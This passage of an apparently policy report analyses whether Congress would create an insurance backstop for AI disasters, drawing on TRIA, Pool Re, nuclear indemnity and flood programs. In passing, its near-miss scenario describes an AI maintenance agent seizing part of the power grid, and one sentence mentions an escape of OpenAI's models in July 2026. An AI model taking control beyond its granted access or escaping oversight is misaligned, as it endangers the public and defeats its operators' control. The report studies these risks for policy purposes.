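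If the risk of an activity stopping had nothing to do with the outcome, a split at least as lopsided as ten of 12 against two of seven would still appear by chance about 3 percent of the time. But the table tests six conditions, and if the tests were independent, the chance that at least one condition would fit this well by luck would be about one in six.

The result also depends on a few debatable entries. The three terrorism rows are coded as cases where activity would partly stop without cover, but later studies of TRIA found little sign of this. Changing those entries to "no" raises the 3 percent figure to 22 percent.

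The cases are also not independent. American insurers cited Pool Re when they asked for TRIA, and a single attack led to TRIA and the pools in France, Germany and Australia. The table probably leaves out many failures, because an idea that never became a bill is hard to find 50 years later. Anyone who fills in such a table also knows how each case ended, which can bias the entries.

The comparison is therefore better for ruling out simple claims than for predicting how Congress would vote. People went without flood cover for 40 years before Congress acted, but it acted on riots after a fairly small loss. The four AI events below are invented, and the judgments about them are only rough guides to what Congress would do.

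### A model failure that halts thousands of businesses

Suppose a faulty update corrupts the output of a popular AI model for four days. About 20,000 businesses that use it for orders, billing and scheduling have to stop work, and they lose $30 billion in total. The model recovers, and nobody is hurt.

Congress would probably not pass a backstop. The 2024 CrowdStrike outage was a smaller version of this event, and no insurance program followed it. As in the pandemic, most business interruption policies would pay nothing without physical damage, so insurers might owe only a small part of the $30 billion. They would have little reason to leave the market suddenly. Most of the businesses would also be working again before a congressional committee could hold a hearing. If the failure stopped payrolls or hospital payments, the government might lend money to the affected organizations, as it did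 after the Change Healthcare attack.

A backstop would become much more likely if insurers owed far more than they expected. Hurricane Andrew changed Florida's market because insurers had to pay twice what they had thought possible. If courts decided that policies that don't mention AI covered most of the $30 billion, reinsurers might exclude AI failures when their contracts next renewed. Businesses would probably campaign for a backstop only if their customers had started requiring AI insurance.

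Repeated failures could lead to a backstop more slowly. If Congress voted relief for three or four AI outages in a few years, members might start asking companies to pay in advance, as Congress did with floods in the 1960s.

### Mass deaths traced to one developer

In this hypothetical case, hospitals use an AI system to set drug doses. A hidden fault kills 2,000 patients before anyone notices, and investigators trace the fault to a single developer that had ignored warnings. If courts awarded an average of $5 million per death, the developer would owe $10 billion.

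Stricter liability is the most likely response. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill, Congress sharply raised what oil companies could owe, and after Deepwater Horizon few politicians were willing to defend BP. An AI developer that had ignored warnings would be even harder to defend. Congress already has draft bills that would make developers easier to sue, and a proposal for taxpayers to share the developer's costs would probably fail.

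Victims might still need public money. OpenAI's reported $300 million of insurance would cover 3 percent of a $10 billion judgment, and insurers might dispute even that. CSIS reports that in February 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend it against thousands of claims that its social media products were addictive. If the developer went bankrupt, Congress could provide ad hoc relief through a one-time fund for the families.

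The childhood vaccine program is the best guide to what might reverse this. Congress would have to want the dosing systems to stay in use, perhaps because they had saved many more patients than the fault killed. The remaining developers would also have to start withdrawing their systems because they could not get insurance, since Congress would have little reason to act if they kept selling. If both happened, Congress might create a compensation program and fund it with a charge on each hospital that used such a system.

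### A hostile state's AI-aided cyberattack

An attack by a foreign government would put the blame on an outsider, as terrorism does. Suppose military hackers use AI agents to break into several American power companies and payment networks at once. The damage comes to $80 billion, and insurers owe $25 billion of it.

This event is the most likely of the four to lead to a backstop. Politicians could help insurers and businesses without appearing to excuse an AI company. Reinsurers would probably withdraw, since a hostile state could attack again and choose different targets. The companies affected would include utilities and banks, which have experienced lobbyists and provide services the government needs. Congress could also amend an existing law.

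TRIA as it stands might not cover the attack. It shares losses only after the Treasury certifies an act of terrorism (Naamane 2025, *Terrorism Risk Insurance Act*). Officials might hesitate to certify an attack by a foreign military as terrorism, and TRIA excludes most losses from a war that Congress has declared. Private policies have a similar problem. The drug company Merck and its insurers litigated for years over whether a war exclusion applied to about $1.4 billion of losses from NotPetya. An appeals court ruled for Merck in 2023, and the parties settled in January 2024, before New Jersey's highest court could hear the case.

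The simplest response would be to extend TRIA to cyberattacks by foreign governments. That would give the United States a backstop for some losses involving AI, but only those caused by such an attack. Losses from a model's accidental failure would still have no cover, but Congress might consider the problem solved and see no need for a general AI backstop.

Several things could prevent even this. If the Treasury certified the attack under the existing law, Congress would have less need to change it. If insurers' newer war exclusions held up in court, insurers would lose little, and the victims rather than the insurers would ask for relief. If investigators needed a year to identify the attacker, public attention might shift to whether the AI developer or the power companies had been careless.

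### A near miss

The last event causes almost no damage. An AI agent that a utility uses for maintenance gains control of part of the power grid, and engineers disconnect it minutes before it would have blacked out several states. A public investigation finds similar agents running at 40 other utilities.

Congress would probably respond to a near miss with rules on testing, access and reporting, but wouldn't promise to pay for losses. A near miss produces no claims, so insurers have no losses to recover from and victims have no reason to organize. Nobody appears to have used the escape of OpenAI's models in July 2026 to propose a backstop.

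AI developers might try to prepare for losses themselves, since an accident at one company could damage the reputation of them all. They could form a mutual insurer, owned by the developers it insures, to cover catastrophes. Trout thinks they are unlikely to form one unless a law requires them to buy the insurance.

A near miss could still lead to a backstop if it frightened reinsurers. The riots of 1967 cost insurers about a tenth as much as Hurricane Betsy, but they persuaded insurers that a much worse riot was possible. A near miss at the 40 utilities in this example could cause similar alarm. If their insurers excluded AI agents at the next renewal and regulators required insurance to run them, the utilities would have to switch the agents off. A government that wanted the agents kept running would face much the same choice as Congress did in 1957, when utilities said they would not run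 reactors without protection.

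## How the timing of a backstop shapes its design

A legislature that writes a backstop before any losses has to guess what the disaster will look like. If it writes the law afterwards, it knows what happened but has less time, and it may fit the law too closely to that one event. Timing may not explain all the differences between laws passed before and after disasters, though, because those laws also dealt with different dangers, sometimes in different countries.

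The American and British terrorism programs help separate these causes. Both governments acted after attacks had driven reinsurers away, so timing cannot explain the differences between the programs.

### The current terms of TRIA and Pool Re

TRIA requires insurers to offer terrorism cover with most kinds of commercial property and liability insurance, and the Treasury shares their losses. *The Reauthorization of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002* (Webel, 2025) describes how this works. The Treasury secretary must certify an attack as terrorism, and can do so only if it causes more than $5 million in insured losses. The Treasury pays only if the year's losses from certified attacks exceed $200 million. Each insurer bears its own losses up to a retention equal to 20 percent of the premiums it earned the year before on eligible policies, and the Treasury pays 80 percent of the insurer's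 losses above that. Once total losses for the year reach $100 billion, neither the Treasury nor the insurers that have met their retentions owe anything more.

Insurers pay nothing in advance for this protection. After an attack, the Treasury recovers money through a surcharge on commercial insurance premiums. The amount it must recover depends on a threshold, which is $58.67 billion for 2026 according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *IMARA Calculation for Calendar Year 2026 Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2025). The Treasury takes the smaller of that threshold and the total insured loss, subtracts the losses that insurers bore themselves, and must collect 140 percent of the difference. It may also recover the rest of its spending, but the surcharge for that part cannot exceed 3 percent of premiums.

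Businesses pay their insurers for terrorism cover. The Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) estimates that insurers earned about $64.1 billion in terrorism premiums from 2003 to 2025, and that captives earned another $13.1 billion. The government has received none of that money and has never had to pay a claim. The arrangement is less generous to insurers than it sounds, because their combined retentions now exceed $60 billion.

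Pool Re works more like an ordinary insurance company. British insurers can choose whether to join, but members must reinsure all their eligible terrorism business with the pool and pay it premiums. Each member covers its own losses up to a set amount before the pool pays. Pool Re has used the premiums to build up a fund of several billion pounds and to buy reinsurance of its own. If the fund and the reinsurance ran out, the British Treasury would lend Pool Re whatever it needed, and Pool Re would repay the loan from later premiums.

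The British Treasury charges Pool Re for its backstop. Under terms agreed in 2015, the Treasury took half of Pool Re's premium income and a quarter of any annual surplus. Pool Re has paid claims after several attacks, including the 1996 Manchester bombing, without borrowing from the government.

| Term | TRIA | Pool Re |
|---|---|---|
| Premium paid to the scheme in advance | None | Yes |
| Insurer's retention | 20 percent of its eligible premiums | Depends on the insurer's terrorism business |
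| What the government does | Pays 80 percent of losses above the retention | Lends to the pool if its money runs out |
| Limit | $100 billion of insured losses a year | No fixed limit |
| Who decides that an attack qualifies | Treasury secretary | Treasury, or a tribunal if the Treasury refuses |
| How the government recovers its money | Surcharge on commercial insurance | Pool repays the loan |
| Expiry | End of 2027, unless renewed | None |

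### Price and retention

The timing of a backstop explains little about whether the government charges for it in advance. Britain and Australia set up terrorism programs after attacks and charge insurers premiums, while the United States charges nothing in advance for its terrorism program. The American flood and riot programs of 1968 did charge premiums, however. Laws written before any loss also vary. Nuclear companies paid a small annual fee from 1957, but rocket companies pay nothing for their backstop.

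Congress probably left out a premium in 2002 because it meant the program to last only three years and wanted terrorism cover to become affordable quickly. The decision has been hard to reverse. In 2026 the House Financial Services Committee voted 49 to 2 against an amendment that would have ordered a study of an annual fee for insurers, as Hermann reports. The amendment would also have cut the government's share of losses to 70 percent and renewed the program for only five years, so some members who voted against it may not have objected to the study. But companies that have had a government backstop for free have good reason to resist paying for it.

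British businesses began paying for Pool Re within months of the Baltic Exchange bombing, but France's failed pandemic plan suggested that a government could not ask businesses for premiums during a crisis. The difference may be that the pandemic had closed many of the businesses that would have paid, whereas the bomb left most of Britain's property owners able to pay and worried about losing their cover. If an AI disaster left most deployers in business, it would be closer to the British case, and even a law passed afterwards could charge a premium.

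Timing seems to matter more for the retention. TRIA's was only 7 percent of premiums in 2003. Pool Re's members at first bore only a small share of each loss and later agreed to bear more. The nuclear insurers of 1957 had no recent catastrophe to pay for, and they offered four times as much coverage as they ever had to another industry. Insurers that have just paid very large claims and lost their own reinsurance can't accept a high retention. Three programs are too few to prove a pattern, but a legislature that waits for an AI disaster should expect the public to bear a larger share of losses at first.

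### What the law covers, and what it asks in return

Laws passed after a disaster tend to be limited to events like it. Congress limited TRIA to attacks on behalf of a foreign person or interest, like those of September 11. The 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, in which an American extremist killed 168 people, would not have qualified. Congress removed the limit in 2007. Pool Re originally covered damage from fire and explosion, the kind IRA bombs caused, and added chemical and nuclear contamination only after September 11.

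Another gap appeared in June 2017, when police closed the area around Borough Market in London for more than a week after an attack. Traders lost income although their premises were undamaged, and Pool Re could not cover such losses until Parliament changed the law in 2019. In both countries, the original definition fitted the attack that preceded it, and legislators widened it later.

The laws for reactors and rockets instead define their coverage by activity. Congress had no earlier accident to model the reactor law on, so any nuclear accident at a licensed reactor could qualify, whatever its cause. The type of danger also matters, because an attack counts as terrorism only if the attacker meant to coerce a government or a population, while nobody needs to know a motive to recognize a nuclear accident.

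That requirement is hard to apply to newer risks. According to Hermann, GAO found in 2025 that many cyberattacks might not meet TRIA's definition because they may not be violent or dangerous and their purpose may be unclear. GAO suggested that any federal program for such attacks might need to be separate and have a clearer trigger.

An official's decision also takes time. The Treasury never certified the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing as an act of terrorism. As first drafted, the U.S. House of Representatives' *TRIA Program Reauthorization Act of 2026* (2026) would have required the Treasury to announce within 30 days that it was considering whether to certify an attack, and then to decide within 90 days of the announcement. An AI failure would be harder to judge in that time, since investigators might need months to establish whether the model, the company using it or an intruder was responsible.

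If Congress wrote an AI backstop after a faulty model update had halted thousands of businesses, the law might cover losses from faulty updates but not from an agent that broke into other companies' systems. A law written beforehand could cover any large loss involving a listed group of models. It would not be modeled on a single disaster, but insurers would find it harder to price because it would cover events nobody had seen.

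Timing has less effect on the conditions a law places on the companies it protects. Congress attached safety reviews to the nuclear law before any accident, but it also attached land-use rules to flood insurance in 1968, after decades of floods. TRIA requires insurers to offer cover but sets no conditions for the businesses that buy it. Webel points out that protective measures work less well against terrorists, who adapt to them, than against storms.

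AI developers can reduce their own risk by testing models and restricting what agents may do, so attaching conditions to a backstop would make more sense for them than for the owners of office towers. GAO similarly recommended that any federal program for cyberattacks include security requirements or incentives. Legislators may also have more bargaining power before a disaster. In 1957, when nobody was waiting for emergency help, the AEC accepted safety amendments to get the indemnity.

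### The law of September 22, 2001

A backstop enacted after a disaster normally pays nothing to that disaster's victims, so they need separate help. After September 11, the Air Transportation Safety and System Stabilization Act provided that help within 11 days, 14 months before TRIA. The Act combined three kinds of help that debates about backstops usually treat separately.

The $15 billion rescue consisted of $5 billion in cash and up to $10 billion in loan guarantees. The law also capped the airlines' liability for the attacks at the amount of their insurance. A new Victim Compensation Fund paid the injured and the families of the dead, and Congress put no limit on its total spending.

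Anyone who took money from the fund had to give up the right to sue the airlines. Kenneth Feinberg, the lawyer who ran it, calculated each award mainly from the victim's lost income, then subtracted life insurance and similar payments. About 97 percent of eligible families of the dead applied. The fund paid roughly $7 billion to the families of 2,880 people who died and to 2,680 injured people.

Congress could act this quickly because it did not have to set a retention or a premium or define a future disaster, and because it left one official to decide what each family received. The speed also led to uneven treatment. The families of those killed in the Oklahoma City bombing had received nothing comparable, and Congress did not extend the fund to them.

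After a deadly AI accident, a law like this could pass long before a backstop. Victims would get money without years of litigation, and the developer would get a cap on its liability. The law could also weaken the case for a backstop, since the developer would no longer face ruinous claims from the accident. But Congress's treatment of the airlines is a poor guide to how generous it would be to an AI developer, because terrorists had attacked the airlines, whereas the public might well blame the developer.

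Even this emergency fund has lasted longer than planned. It was supposed to stop taking applications in December 2003, but Congress reopened it in a law signed in 2011, mainly for people who had become ill from the dust at the attack sites, and in 2019 extended it to 2090.

A backstop can pay for earlier injuries if legislators choose to cover them. The 1986 childhood vaccine program accepted claims for vaccinations given before it began, and Congress paid those claims from general revenue. But victims were already part of the campaign for that law. The September 11 victims had no similar role in the negotiations over TRIA, because a separate fund was already compensating them.

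### How a three-year program lasted

Congress wrote in TRIA that the program was temporary, meant to last until private insurers could take over. It has since renewed the program four times, and in 2026 it passed a bill to renew it again.

| Law | Program ends | Retention, as a share of premiums | Federal share above the retention | Minimum losses in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 2005 | 7 percent, rising to 15 | 90 percent | None |
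| 2005 | 2007 | 17.5 percent, rising to 20 | 90 percent, then 85 | $50 million, then $100 million |
| 2007 | 2014 | 20 percent | 85 percent | $100 million |
| 2015 | 2020 | 20 percent | 85 percent, falling to 80 | $100 million, rising to $200 million |
| 2019 | 2027 | 20 percent | 80 percent | $200 million |
| 2026 bill | 2034 | 20 percent | 80 percent | $200 million |

The early renewals moved much of the risk from the Treasury to insurers. Under the 2002 law, an insurer with $1 billion of eligible premiums and a $500 million loss in 2003 would have paid $113 million and the Treasury $387 million. Under the present terms, the insurer would pay $260 million and the Treasury $240 million. The 2005 law also removed several kinds of insurance from the program, including most professional liability cover. That would matter if Congress extended TRIA to cover AI, because many claims over bad AI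 advice would fall under professional liability policies.

The 2007 law required the Treasury to recover 133 percent of the amount subject to mandatory recoupment, and the 2015 law raised this to 140 percent. Webel notes that the deadline for collecting the money matches the ten-year period the Congressional Budget Office uses to estimate what a bill will cost.

The program lapsed once, for 12 days, after Congress failed to renew it before the end of 2014. Some insurers had written policies that excluded terrorism if the law expired, and those exclusions took effect. A private market had not replaced the government after 12 years, but this was weak evidence that it never could, because insurers knew the program would probably return and had little reason to develop a product for the gap.

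Pressure to tighten the terms has since faded. One reason, according to the Congressional Research Service, is that the program might end up sharing very little risk if Congress kept raising the private share. The amount insurers must cover themselves also rises automatically as their premiums grow, so the government's share of a given loss can shrink without a new law.

In 2026 the House and Senate started with different bills to renew the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA). The House bill, introduced by Mike Flood of Nebraska, raised the minimum loss for certifying an attack and set deadlines for the Treasury's decision. It passed on June 29 by 373 votes to 15 (Recamara, 2026, *Senate committee clears TRIA extension as brokers flag market uncertainty*). *House Passes Congressman Flood's Terrorism Risk Insurance Reauthorization Bill* (Office of Congressman Mike Flood, 2026) called renewal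 one of the "must-pass measures of this Congress".

The Senate instead passed its own bill, which extended the program to 2034 without changing its terms. Business groups supported the bill, including the country's largest, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *Support for S. 4395, the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program Reauthorization Act* (2026). The Senate Banking Committee approved it 24 to 0, and the full Senate passed it on September 28 without a recorded vote, according to *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop* (Hemenway, 2026).

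The House then gave up its own version and passed the Senate's on December 8 by a vote of 379 to 23 (LegiList, *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program Reauthorization Act of 2026*, 2026). That sent the bill to President Trump for signature (Hemenway, *Extension of Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Heads to President's Desk*, 2026). Representative Maxine Waters told the House that the annual defense bill would include the House's changes (House Financial Services Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Maxine Waters Floor Statement in Support of Bipartisan Bill*, 2026).

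Congress did not use the renewal to add a program for cyber or AI losses. FDD (2026) had asked the Treasury to recommend a cyber program in its June report, but none of the report's six main conclusions recommends one. If Trump signs the bill, supporters of a wider backstop will have to find a different bill or wait until the 2030s for another renewal deadline.

### Romano and Coffee on laws written in a crisis

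Two American law professors disagree about whether a legislature should trust the laws it writes after a disaster, a dispute that began with financial regulation. Roberta Romano of Yale criticized the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in July 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. In a 2005 article, she reviewed research on several of the act's main rules, such as its ban on accounting firms selling certain other services to companies they audit. Most of the studies gave little reason to think these rules would prevent fraud.

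Romano developed the argument in *Regulating in the Dark* (2012). Legislators in a crisis have to act before anyone understands what went wrong, so they adopt proposals that advocates had prepared earlier for other reasons. A bad law is then hard to repeal in the United States, because both chambers of Congress and the president must agree. Romano proposes a sunset clause, under which the law expires unless the legislature votes to renew it after a serious review.

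John Coffee of Columbia answered in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012), named after the main American banking law that followed the 2008 financial crisis. He argues that in ordinary times a small industry with a lot at stake will defeat a large public that pays little attention, and that the public can win only during a crisis. Afterwards attention fades, and the industry works to weaken the law. A sunset clause would make that easier, because the industry would only have to block renewal to end the law.

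The disagreement depends on who would benefit if the law expired. Coffee was considering rules that an industry dislikes. With a backstop, insurers and their customers want the law to continue, while taxpayers largely ignore it. By Coffee's reasoning, a sunset clause would therefore do little harm to a backstop, but the backstop's terms would gradually shift in the industry's favor.

TRIA's record supports some of this. Congress has renewed the law each time it was due to expire, and CIAT, the business coalition formed in 2002, still campaigns for renewal and doubts that private insurers could replace the program. But Congress also tightened the terms in 2005, 2007 and 2015, which is what Romano would hope for but not what one would expect from Coffee's theory. Because the law would otherwise have expired, its supporters had to bargain with members who disliked the program. Since 2015, however,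 Congress has renewed it twice without changing the main terms, even though the Treasury now collects far better data than anyone had in 2002.

An AI law could easily combine public money for insurers with safety duties for developers. If the whole law expired on one date, developers that valued the backstop would have to accept the duties again to keep it. If only the duties expired, Coffee's warning would apply in full, because the industry could let them lapse and keep the money. Romano's case for a sunset is therefore stronger when the backstop and the duties expire together.

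### A $60 billion AI loss under three arrangements

The Treasury already asks insurers to estimate their losses from hypothetical attacks. The 2026 scenario was a physical and cyber attack on data centers in Ashburn, Virginia, that also disrupted the cloud services running there. The Federal Insurance Office reports that insurers expected to owe about $14.6 billion, including $12.9 billion under cyber policies. The losses fell so heavily on some insurers that the Treasury would have paid about $4.8 billion, even though the total was far below insurers' combined retentions. It would then have collected 140 percent of that sum, or about $6.8 billion, from businesses across the country.

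TRIA would not cover losses from an accidental AI failure. To compare possible designs, suppose a fault in one model causes $60 billion of losses to the businesses that use it, all in 2026. The developer's contracts shield it from liability, so the businesses recover nothing from it directly. In the two cases with a scheme, the businesses all have insurance that covers the full loss, no insurer fails, and nobody spends money on lawsuits. These assumptions are all invented, and the last three are optimistic.

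The first arrangement is a law that copies TRIA's 2026 terms but covers AI failures. Suppose the insurers involved earned $100 billion in eligible premiums the previous year, and each has losses above its retention.

1. Insurers pay their retentions, which are 20 percent of $100 billion, or $20 billion.
2. The government pays 80 percent of the remaining $40 billion, or $32 billion. Insurers pay the other $8 billion, which brings their total to $28 billion.
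3. The Treasury subtracts that $28 billion from the $58.67 billion threshold, leaving $30.67 billion. It must collect 140 percent of this, or about $42.9 billion.
4. It collects the money over three years from businesses that pay about $319 billion a year in eligible premiums. The surcharge comes to roughly 4.5 percent. The Treasury chooses not to recover anything more.

The government ends up $10.9 billion better off than if the accident had never happened. On these assumptions, it would break even on a loss of about $70 billion, and a $100 billion loss would cost it about $32 billion. For smaller losses, the scheme is in effect an expensive loan to the insurance market. Companies that never used AI would help repay it, and the developer would pay nothing.

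A layered industry pool would combine features of Pool Re and the current nuclear system. Suppose the law has been in force for five years without a large claim.

1. Insurers pay the first $5 billion.
2. The pool pays $10 billion from its fund, having saved $2 billion of premiums in each of the five years.
3. Reinsurers that sold cover to the pool pay the next $5 billion.
4. AI developers contribute $15 billion after the accident, much as reactor owners would after a nuclear one.
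5. The government lends the pool the last $25 billion. Buyers of AI insurance repay it through premiums of $2.5 billion a year for ten years, or for about 13 years if the government charges 4 percent interest.

Without a scheme, most of the damage would be uninsured. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses from failures at the companies that supply AI models, at least until they can measure the risk. Suppose such exclusions leave insurers owing $15 billion, and Congress votes another $15 billion of ad hoc relief. The businesses would then bear the remaining $30 billion.

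| Who pays, in billions of dollars | TRIA-style scheme, at first | TRIA-style scheme, in the end | Industry pool, at first | Industry pool, in the end | No scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurers and reinsurers | 28 | 28 | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| Buyers of insurance | 0 | 42.9 | 10 | 35 | 0 |
| AI developers | 0 | 0 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Government | 32 | −10.9 | 25 | 0 | 15 |
| Businesses the failure harmed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
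| Total | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The figures leave out interest, and the relief payment is a guess, since Congress might vote nothing or cover most of the loss. GAO distinguishes between explicit exposure, which TRIA creates by legally obliging the government to pay, and implicit exposure, which comes from people expecting the government's help. Without a scheme, the government would avoid the explicit exposure but still have the implicit kind.

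The date of the law matters most for the industry pool. If the same accident came one year after the law instead of five, the pool would have saved $2 billion instead of $10 billion, and the government would have to lend $33 billion. A TRIA-style scheme needs no savings, so it could offer the same protection on its first day as it would later. That makes it the easier design to adopt quickly. But if Congress acts only after the $60 billion accident, neither scheme would pay for that accident, and the table's last column shows the results for its victims.

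## Whether to write the law before the disaster

People who want a public backstop in place before an AI disaster argue that the government will end up paying anyway. Few people would believe a government that said it would never cover the losses, because it could not easily refuse help once hospitals had closed or thousands of people had lost their savings. Companies that expect this help have less reason to prevent a disaster or insure against one. Supporters therefore argue that the government would do better to promise the help in writing and ask for premiums and safety measures in return.

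The conclusion depends on several independent claims. A government may be unable to refuse aid to the victims but still able to refuse it to the company that harmed them. A written promise could also make companies less careful than an unwritten one if the government misprices it.

### The Samaritan's dilemma

The economist James Buchanan described the underlying problem in a 1975 essay, "The Samaritan's Dilemma". A Samaritan wants to help someone in need and wants that person to work. Sescon's *The conditional altruist and the Samaritan's dilemma* reproduces Buchanan's game, in which each player ranks the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). The Samaritan's ranking comes first in each cell.

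| | Recipient works more | Recipient works less |
|---|---|---|
| Samaritan helps | 4, 3 | 3, 4 |
| Samaritan refuses | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

The Samaritan does better by helping, whatever the recipient does. The recipient knows this and works less, so the Samaritan gets 3 instead of 4. The recipient would work more if they believed a threat to refuse help, but carrying out the threat would hurt the Samaritan too. Buchanan wrote that "we may be simply too compassionate for our well-being". According to ProMarket, he thought Samaritans needed the courage to bear the pain of refusing help now to change how people behave later, and feared that most had lost that courage.

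AI is closer to a second version of the game, in which the Samaritan would rather not help someone who is making an effort but can't refuse someone who isn't. A government doesn't want to pay a careful developer that has had no accident. But the developer decides how much to spend on safety years before the government decides whether to help, so the developer can take possible help into account.

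One remedy is to set rules in advance and have an independent agent apply them. But a legislature can overrule its agent, and it would be under great pressure to do so after a disaster. GAO had the same doubt about pandemic plans that would have denied aid to businesses without insurance.

Another remedy is to change the kind of help. Sescon argues that the dilemma arises only when help replaces the recipient's own effort. In one example, a farming household that receives more food than it needs cuts its work from four hours to two. If it instead receives a small tractor and training, and has spare land to farm, it works eight hours. A backstop open only to developers that test their models and limit what agents can do would be more like the tractor, because they would have to make an effort to qualify.

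Insurance can serve the same purpose. *Altruism, the Samaritan's Dilemma, and Government Transfer Policy* (Coate, 1995) shows that poor people who expect charity may go without insurance, and that a government can avoid this waste by giving them insurance instead of cash. Congress created flood insurance in 1968 with a similar aim. *Solving Congress's Samaritan's Dilemma* describes the program as a politically acceptable way to cut back on relief, since most property owners were supposed to pay premiums that roughly matched their risk.

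### Whom the government would rescue

Victims of an AI disaster would probably get public money. Michel-Kerjan and Volkman Wise (2011) describe a cycle in which people expect at least as much relief as the victims of earlier disasters received, and politicians feel they have to give more each time. But the pattern has exceptions. The families of those killed in the Oklahoma City bombing never received anything like the payments from the September 11 fund.

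The government's promise to developers is much less certain. Congress rescued the airlines in 2001 after terrorists attacked them, but it did not rescue BP after its 2010 oil spill. Trout and colleagues argue that no government can credibly rule out rescuing a critical part of the economy, and they cite an estimate that AI investment added more than 1 percentage point to American economic growth in 2025. That makes the government more likely to rescue the industry, although it could save a developer's data centers and services while letting its shareholders lose everything.

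Having the government pay victims does not by itself make an AI developer careless. If the government paid them and then billed the developer, as Congress arranged for oil spills, the developer would have as much to lose as before.

Suppose a developer with $20 billion of assets has a 1 percent chance each year of a $50 billion accident, and a safety measure costing $80 million a year would halve that chance. The measure would prevent an average of $250 million of harm a year, so the public would want the developer to buy it. The developer's own choice would depend on how much it saves by being safer.

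| What the developer expects | Its saving per year | Does it buy the measure? |
|---|---|---|
| No help | $100 million | Yes |
| An even chance of a complete rescue | $50 million | No |
| A backstop above $5 billion, with a flat fee | $25 million | No |
| A backstop above $5 billion, with a fee that matches the risk | $250 million | Yes |

In this example, expecting a rescue makes the developer less careful, as supporters of early action say. But a written promise with a flat fee makes it even less careful, because it can lose only its $5 billion retention and pays the same fee however safe its system is. The original nuclear indemnity had this flaw because its fee depended on a reactor's size rather than its safety. A written backstop improves on an unwritten promise only if it charges less for safer systems or requires the safety measure directly.

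### Setting a price without past losses

The most detailed pricing plan comes from Trout, whose 2024 paper proposes an AI Disaster Insurance Program. Developers would have to join if they trained a model above a set level of effective compute, which is the computing power used, adjusted for the efficiency of the training methods. A government agency would estimate how much harm various disasters would do, and experts would estimate how likely each one was in a regular survey, perhaps every year.

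Developers know the most about their own models and have the strongest reason to understate the danger. To address this, Trout proposes a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an estimate and predicts how the other experts will answer. The method pays more for answers that are more common than the experts predicted. If they expected 10 percent of experts to put the risk above 1 percent a year and 20 percent did, those who gave that answer would earn a bonus. In theory, an expert who thinks most of the others are honest does best by being honest too.

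Most of the respondents would be independent experts. The program could also exclude a developer's own estimate when calculating that developer's fee. Developers could still collude to give low estimates, but each would be tempted to break the agreement because a higher estimate would raise its competitors' fees. Trout would add heavy fines for collusion and rewards for people who reported it.

Some of the fees would pay for safety research through a matching formula that favors projects with many contributors. The formula adds up the square roots of the contributions and squares the total. If four developers each gave $1 million to a project, it would receive $16 million, including $12 million from the government. If one developer gave $4 million, the government would add nothing. This would steer public money toward research that several developers found useful.

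Trout acknowledges that both mechanisms need more testing. The survey rewards experts for honesty, but honest experts can still be badly wrong. In 1957, experts estimated the annual chance of a major reactor accident at between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. At those odds, a fair annual fee per reactor to cover a $7 billion accident would have been anywhere from $7 to $70,000.

Insurers could help with the other half of the calculation, the size of the loss. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose that the government ask them to estimate what various AI disasters would cost, as the Treasury does each year for terrorism. The Treasury's 2026 exercise imagined an attack on Virginia data centers. It gave insurers the exact coordinates of a plane crash and told them to assume that cloud service would return within a week. Insurers then worked out what they would owe, what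 other insurers would owe and what would be left for the government.

Since 2017, all but the smallest insurers in the terrorism program have had to take part in its exercises, and at least 90 percent of those asked have responded. Private exercises are much smaller. More than 700 companies may have taken part in the 2017 exercise, compared with 57 underwriting firms in a 2023 exercise at the Lloyd's insurance market in London. Carpenter and colleagues estimate that the whole terrorism program costs $4 million to $7 million a year to run, so an AI version of the exercise would probably be cheap.

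They admit that AI disasters might spread across the world or set off further disasters, which would be hard to capture in one scenario. But they argue that an AI-aided cyberattack or a biological weapon would cause kinds of damage insurers already know how to estimate. They also expect the exercise to calm exaggerated fears, because underwriters would have to put numbers on each scenario.

The exercise would also miss uninsured damage, because insurers would estimate only what their policies cover. An insurer that had excluded AI would report a small loss even if its customers faced ruin, so the Treasury would need to ask about uninsured damage as well. The estimates would show how much a disaster might cost, but not how likely it was. If insurers thought the government would owe $32 billion and experts put the annual chance between 0.1 and 2 percent, the fair premium would be between $32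 million and $640 million a year.

### Who pays first, and when to begin

In July 2026, Trout and colleagues proposed a broader plan in which private insurers would cover the first losses from an AI catastrophe, the AI industry would together cover the next layer, and the government would pay the rest. They base it on the nuclear system, which they describe as having about $500 million from insurers, about $13 billion from reactor owners, and a government layer above that. But large reactors no longer have a guaranteed government layer, so an AI law with one would commit taxpayers to more than the nuclear law does today.

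In return for a backstop, the government could require security measures and disclosure, and spend the premiums on dealing with disruption caused by AI. It could also give insurers summary scores from its classified tests of whether models help people build weapons or attack computer systems, which no private evaluator could produce. But governments can require safety measures without offering money, as Illinois did in July when it required audits and incident reports. A backstop is therefore most useful for getting things that ordinary regulation could not, such as premiums paid before any harm occurs.

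The argument for hurrying relies heavily on September 11, which Trout and colleagues treat as a warning of what a sudden loss of AI insurance could do. They put the total economic cost of the attacks at about $150 billion in today's money, including $42 billion for destroyed property and $14 billion for lost lives. But they attribute most of the rest to frightened consumers, and later studies of TRIA also give little support to the comparison. A backstop might keep insurance available after an AI disaster without restoring people's trust in AI.

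In a September 2026 CSIS paper, Gregory Allen agrees on the layers but would go more slowly. He argues that Congress should first create a national database of AI incidents and have regulators identify which losses businesses can't insure. A backstop passed without that information, he writes, would be "authorized in the dark". Allen also wants the law to specify what kind of model failure it covers, what total losses activate it and which official decides. Otherwise, he warns, lawsuits over the trigger could take up the program's first ten years.

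Allen thinks Price-Anderson is a better model than TRIA because it leaves the industry with more to lose, but he warns against copying it closely. Regulators know where every reactor is, while companies have built AI models into millions of business processes, with no single agency overseeing them. An AI law would have to decide how much of the loss each company should bear, from the developer to the business that used the model.

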